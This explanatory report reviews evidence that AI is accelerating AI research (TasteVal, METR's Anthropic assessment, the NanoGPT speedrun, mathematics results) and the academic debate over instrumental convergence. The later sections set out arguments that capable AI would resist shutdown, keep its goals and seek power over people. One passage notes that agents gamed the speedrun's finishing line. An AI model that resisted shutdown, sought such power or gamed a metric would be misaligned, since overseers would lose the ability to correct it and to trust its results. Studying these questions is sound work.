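The main score is the compute multiplier, which is the number of hours the best expert needs on the chip to reach a certain result, divided by the number the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the score covers only seven tasks because Opus 5.5 refused to do the eighth. The comparison otherwise puts the model at a disadvantage, because it sets the model's average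 over six runs per task against the best human attempt.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress slows during an attempt. If an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that is always five points ahead reaches 100 in half the time. Its multiplier is therefore 2, but its final score is only 5 percent higher.

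The faster trend matters for the argument over compute bottlenecks because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as doubling the compute for them. It also bears on the 15 percent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate of 9 percent per ECI point left out research taste, and on TasteVal each extra ECI point now goes with a multiplier about 16 percent higher. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, if this carried over to a fully automated laboratory, acceleration would sustain itself under most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the remaining inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations,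 not forecasts.

There is reason to doubt that it carries over, because every task has a quick, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

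The models had weaknesses as researchers too. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system look for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result probably reflects the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip more than a difference between people and AI.

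### Correcting a researcher's next step

Anthropic tested similar judgement on real work. From sessions between January and March 2026, it collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction while investigating a problem with Claude. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

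This does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when it knew the researchers had chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly in over two thirds of their decisions.

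The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence because all the models were tested on the same moments. But the sample is small, and a Claude model was the judge. An assistant that often notices a wrong turn could still save a researcher a lot of time, if the researcher can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

In both tests, people had already chosen the problem. Judging the choice of problem is harder, partly because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from pairs of safety research proposals, looking for pairs on which researchers agreed. Even so, it estimated that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time.

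### How far money spent on AI keeps paying off

Results also depend on how much room for improvement is left. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

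METR (2026) tested AI on code that had far less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000, and that each further 1 percent improvement was costing roughly $2,500.

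In July 2026, METR reported a test in which it let six models work on a recent version of the code, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the model would improve the code more than a person would, and with a larger one it would improve it less.

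GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other changes exploited the exact finishing line, for example by stopping as soon as the model touched the target. People working on the speedrun have produced ideas that are useful well beyond it. METR (2026) gives the example of Muon, a training method later adopted by the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

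Even if an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. According to METR, agents may be limited in the kinds of improvement they can find, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. This is a serious problem for the idea that a company could get an intelligence explosion by running a million copies of one model, unless each new model can find improvements that are noticeably harder to find.

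Newer models seem to get further. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar amount. If AI eventually kept its advantage over humans at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and by many definitions that kind of research would be automated.

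The dollar figures are uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 if a 1 percent improvement costs people $2,500, but it drops to $120 if the improvement costs $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were already available. The finding that autonomous AI had barely contributed to the speedrun therefore applies to models that are now at least two generations old.

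Surprisingly, the study's human volunteers did not face diminishing returns. They needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent reduction in training time, even as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this would put β close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its count of hours leaves out research elsewhere that the volunteers borrowed from.

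### From bounded tasks to a research programme

Current AI is good at research tasks with a fixed goal and a quick way to check progress, and it beats experts on some of them. But research also includes other kinds of work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging can be hard to do by trial and error, because a nearly correct diagnosis may leave the program just as broken as a wild guess would. These failures show that AI can't yet do all research work, but they don't show how much it can't do.

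Success on a small problem may also fail to carry over to a large one. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

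Suppose half of a company's compute for experiments goes to small ones like those in TasteVal and half to large training runs, where AI's judgement gives no advantage. A multiplier of 2.3 on the first half would make the whole programme only about 1.4 times as efficient. If the lack of a clear score halved the multiplier to 1.15, the overall gain would fall from about 40 percent to about 7 percent.

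The same calculation could be too pessimistic. Better small experiments might rule out bad ideas before anybody uses a month of compute on them, which would also make the large runs more productive. The tests also limit AI in ways a company would not. On TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford about 30 AI attempts for the price of one expert attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain in efficiency.

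Most of these tests also have AI work alone or compete with people, whereas in companies people and AI work together. A researcher who chooses the problem and leaves the tuning to an agent might do much better than either would alone. But METR warns that a person working with AI can also do worse than a person alone, as happened in the 2025 trial.

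## Records from inside AI companies and recent results in mathematics

People and AI already work together on research every day inside AI companies, and the companies record a lot of the output. Anthropic has published some of its figures, and in the autumn of 2026 it let METR inspect others that remain private.

### Lines of code and successful sessions

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Its share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By Anthropic's count, the number of lines each engineer merged per day did not change from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

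Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI also makes it easy to do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would presumably never have put somebody on that job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than that much of an engineer's time.

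Anthropic also measures how often Claude finishes a job without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is closer to a measure of research than a count of lines of code is, but another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and the rate also shifts when people change what they ask for. People still choose the problems and review the results. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

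### What a fourfold gain would mean

The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate comes from a March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work that AI makes easy. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

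In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey in which Anthropic asked its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, but agreed for other reasons that the risk was very low.

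A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that most respondents share. If most people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, then asking 130 of them will still produce an overestimate.

It is also unclear what "four times as much" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings. One is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. A much stronger one, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, is that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. Hiring four times as many people would help less than that, because a larger staff has to coordinate.

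Redwood calculated what the strong meaning would imply. It assumed that the pace of research on algorithms rises with the 0.55 power of labour speed if compute for experiments is fixed. It also assumed that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The table applies these assumptions to Redwood's own guess, the survey's answer, the amount needed to double progress, and a later figure from Anthropic's staff.

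| Labour speed-up | Pace of algorithm research | Pace of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 (March 2026 poll) | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 (October 2026 polls) | 3.92 times | 2.95 times |

A true fourfold gain would therefore have brought Anthropic close to doubling its overall progress, which Redwood thought very unlikely. The exponent is a guess, though, and the result depends heavily on it. With an exponent of 0.3, which Redwood also considers somewhat plausible, instead of 0.55, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about a third, and with 0.7 it slightly more than doubles it.

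Anthropic used a very different conversion, estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it was observing, or about fortyfold. Redwood replied that a real fortyfold gain would do much more than double progress, but acknowledged that the estimate might make sense if the survey mostly captured people's general impressions. If so, putting the fourfold figure into a model of research would not give a meaningful answer.

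### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast the models improve, which is a more direct approach than looking at how productive people feel. From August to October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

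The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

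When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be due to the low starting point.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, an explanation that the public models alone would allow. Mowshowitz also notes that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A combination of a jump and faster growth is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched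 the data quite well.

All of these estimates show some acceleration, and most show a lot. At twice its old rate, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress in one year. An intelligence explosion would need several times that pace.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said this information could help other developers accelerate, which may well be true.

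METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, or in which direction any error would lie.

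Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements shows some of what outsiders miss. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

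Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

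### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring well or adopting a better training method. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR called the judgement substantially uncertain.

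Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In October, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

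Cotra thinks a figure of that size could be roughly right. If training compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up at around tenfold by now. Redwood's 5.3 is lower partly because it leaves out this effect.

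The agreement between 10 and 12 is limited evidence, because Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress and works backwards to the labour speed-up this would need. If AI had multiplied the pace by only 1.4, Redwood's formula would give a labour speed-up of about 2.4, and the poll figures would be far too high.

A rival explanation starts from an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not good enough then to be a plausible cause.

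nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments that later took up METR's report, argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. So the best models in the industry did not speed up twice and end up improving four times as fast. Each company doubled its pace once, at different times. Anthropic's doubling may then be the same gain from reasoning and reinforcement learning, arriving later.

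This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers are included. If AI assistance doubles progress, OpenAI, which has its own coding agents, should show a second acceleration in addition to the one in 2024. nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration for each company, but published scores leave out anything OpenAI has not released. METR may have good reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

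If AI assistance caused the faster pace, better models should raise it again, whereas a new training method raises it only once, until somebody finds another. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". A single year at a higher rate is too short to show whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

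### The wave of solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is one field where decades of progress have arrived in months. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

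In djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can search for, and leaves the deep proofs to people.

OpenAI released the largest batch, 372 results, on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be tiny compared with the cost of the years mathematicians had spent on some of these problems.

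The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled an essay that November *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The speed of the change in mathematics was a major reason for his new view that AI would soon match the best AI researchers. The results in mathematics do remove one reason for doubting this, the belief that AI can only recombine what people already know and will fail at problems that have defeated every expert. They also show that AI can go from the level of a gifted teenager to the front of a field in less than two years.

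The results are much weaker evidence that AI progress speeds up further AI progress, because proving a theorem does not usually produce a better AI system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expected some to follow once people or AI systems had understood and applied the new ideas.

The six-month count may also overstate how quickly AI will solve problems in the long run. Mathematicians had built up a stock of open problems over decades, and a system that reaches a new level of ability can solve all those within its range almost at once. After that, the pace depends on how quickly AI systems improve. AI research also has a stock of untested ideas, so it could see a similar burst of progress, but that burst could end suddenly once the backlog runs out.

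Mathematicians can also make a lot of progress just by thinking, but AI researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu got opposite results when they estimated how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and a program such as Lean can verify every step of one written in its formal language. OpenAI provided complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of its 372 results. Much of AI research lacks an equally clear test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores in TasteVal, the models appeared to be much worse at choosing experiments. METR's evidence of a twofold acceleration also comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, so it does not establish how far the gains extend to other work.

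Anthropic would reply that most AI progress comes from researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at this. Much of the work can also be scored, for example by how fast a program runs or how much compute a small model needs to reach a given standard. In those areas, the comparison with mathematics seems fair, and it would be surprising if AI did not soon do most of the work.

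It is less convincing for changes that researchers can test only at full scale. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results, a success rate of around 9 percent. That was good enough because each attempt required few resources and the failures did no harm. A company could accept the same success rate for ideas that it can test on small models in an afternoon, but it could not try 4,000 ideas that each needed a training run lasting months.

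## The theoretical case that capable AI would seek power, and its critics

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet, along with everyone on it, into computers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites this as an example of the worry that intelligent machines would seek power. The story illustrates the second claim, that capable AI would seek power and give people no weight. The machine would not need to be hostile to people to do this, because more computers would help it reach its goal and nothing in that goal would give it a reason to spare anyone.

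### Why most goals would favour power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and their goals, improving themselves and acquiring resources.

The standard example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It would play no chess while switched off, so it should try to stay on (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*), even if it doesn't fear death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to changes in the robot's goals. The robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, such as a system so short of money that it lets a marketer pay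 to change its goals.

Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to calculate digits of pi, and its intelligence alone would not make it care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some means of reaching them. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. All of these would help a system calculate pi, and people might get in the way by switching it off or by using resources it could use.

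In 2014, Bostrom inferred that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged this by claiming to see only the outlines of an argument.

Joe Carlsmith later spelled the argument out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives Carlsmith's premises, which run roughly as follows:

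1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
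6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence is the main support for premise 4, since it gives a misaligned system a reason to seek power whatever its goal. It also supports premise 3, because it is hard to think of a useful goal that power would not serve.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues asked whether this reasoning was more than a projection of human ambition onto machines. In a small example of their mathematics, an agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, to a junction where it can choose any of three end states. It stays in its end state forever and cares only about the reward there. Going left might represent shutdown.

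Suppose the reward in each end state is an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best state is on the right three times in four. If there were 99 end states on the right and one on the left, going right would be best 99 times in a hundred. The agent goes right because the best state is usually there, not because it values freedom or fears shutdown.

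The theorem itself does not require random draws. Any four rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the largest reward is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved that, in much larger environments too, if one set of options contains a copy of another with the states relabelled, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem does not, in general, give the size of the majority.

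They defined the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In this example, the choice that is usually best also leads to more power.

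The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a reward that depends only on the state. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The strongest assumption is that the agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks usually involve some hidden information and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to still apply.

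They also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove this. They wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else, and gave an example of an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

### From finding power useful to seeking control

Thorstad does not deny that power is useful, but he objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim. Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with most goals, many agents would pursue them. Even if that is true, it does not establish how far the agents would go. Carlsmith's argument requires them to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

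Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would steal money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Thorstad leaves the bank alone in this example because he gives weight to other people. A system that cared only about digits of pi would have no such reason, so the bank would be safe only if robbing it was too risky or too much trouble. Instrumental convergence gives the system a motive to seek power, and indifference removes much of what would hold it back. An argument that AI would seek control over people therefore also has to show that it would be indifferent to them, or close to it.

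Thorstad also thinks that Turner and colleagues did not prove what the argument needs, which is that a system would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would make such an attempt harder to stop, but it does not show that a system would make one. Power in the theorem's sense means being well placed to achieve a range of goals, which would be just as useful to a system that wanted to save the whales.

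Thorstad then applies the theorem to a case where it favours harmless behaviour. In a version of his example, the designer replaces the shutdown state on the left with ten harmless states, in each of which the system counts a different kind of sheep. Ten of the thirteen end states are now on the left, so if each gets its own random reward, going left is best ten times in thirteen. Either the designer has found an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that the ten states are practically the same and treat them as one. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up on predicting behaviour by counting states.

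The objection defeats an argument that merely counts options, because options matter only if they differ in ways the agent cares about. For a system calculating pi, having twice as many computers matters, but the kind of sheep in the world does not. The case for power-seeking can still be defended, but only with an assumption about the system's goals that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

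### What follows from random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has desires and that people should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. On these assumptions, an agent with only two options is equally likely to choose either, because every set of desires that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other.

Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more options or makes several choices in a row. One is that, if the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Another is that it tends to keep its desires. In a simple case, keeping them lets the agent choose between two outcomes later, whereas changing them would commit it to a third. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is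 one the agent can reach by keeping its desires.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a new prize each day for four days and can take only one. On the first day, it compares one prize with the best of the other three, so it waits three times in four. The example with four end states gives the same result, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the basic mathematics.

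They disagree about what it implies. Gallow argues that having more choices is different from having more power, or even from staying alive. In one example, an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most nine rounds, it has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to follow any of these plans would probably play, even though this might kill it.

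This seems an odd way for an intelligent agent to behave. It happens because Gallow's random desires can attach a separate value to every possible history, so the agent might especially want to survive exactly four rounds. A system that cared only about digits of pi would stop at once, because it would lose digits by dying and gain none from extra rounds. Gallow chose this model deliberately, because a real agent might care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself, and ruling this out means assuming something about its desires.

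Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a system's goals concern only results or also its own actions. If they concern only results, resources and survival are useful for a very wide range of goals. A system whose goals also concern its own actions might have an aversion to taking over computers that outweighs any benefit of doing so.

Gallow also argues that the drawbacks of pursuing power must be weighed against its usefulness. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI system that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by gathering resources first, because that would delay the delivery. And an act can be more likely than each alternative but still unlikely. People choosing a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick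 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

### A partial defence of the thesis

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to both critics and finds some truth in the thesis. Tarsney says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position improves the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it.

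Survival roughly fits this definition, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Resources such as money and compute fit less exactly, since they help with most goals but perhaps not all.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with random goals would do. One case in the proof illustrates this with two options and four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome and raise its probability to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

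| The agent's goal | Chance of success with the first option | Chance of success with the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Reach one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy wants the first kind of power, and one whose goal is hard to satisfy wants the second, so the prediction again depends on the goal.

The problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost anything has nearly every kind of power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about such an agent than about one in a world like today's, where even the strongest have rivals and bids for power are risky. Whether a singularity is unlikely matters here because an intelligence explosion is one way that a single system might get so far ahead. In a world of many competing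 systems, the same goals might lead only to modest steps, such as asking for a larger budget.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can gain power without anyone else losing it. In one example, friends are ordering pizza, and each would accept whatever anyone else suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. People and AI systems compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard.

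### Systems that only lean towards a goal

All these models assume an agent that consistently picks whatever best serves its goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether advanced AI would behave this way. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that tends to bring about an outcome in many situations but doesn't take every opportunity to do so. Perfect maximisation would require impossible amounts of computing, so every real agent, including every person, is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

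Grace imagines a range of thermostats. A simple one turns the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and the most extreme one keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. All of them are "trying" to keep the room at the same temperature, but only the last seeks power. Similarly, a household robot made from a huge number of fixed responses could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier.

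One reply is that companies will want systems with more agency because they get more done. Grace answers that customers also want to avoid nasty surprises. Many employers would rather have someone who follows the rules than someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. If extreme pursuit of a goal is dangerous, it will cause smaller problems first, giving customers a reason to buy something milder. Grace accepts that customers might still buy systems with more agency than is good for everyone else, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

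Another reply is that inconsistent systems would notice that they were wasting opportunities and correct themselves. Grace thinks there may be some pressure to do this, but doubts that it always leads to consistency. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they remain circular if the system tries to fix them by rating oranges and pears equally.

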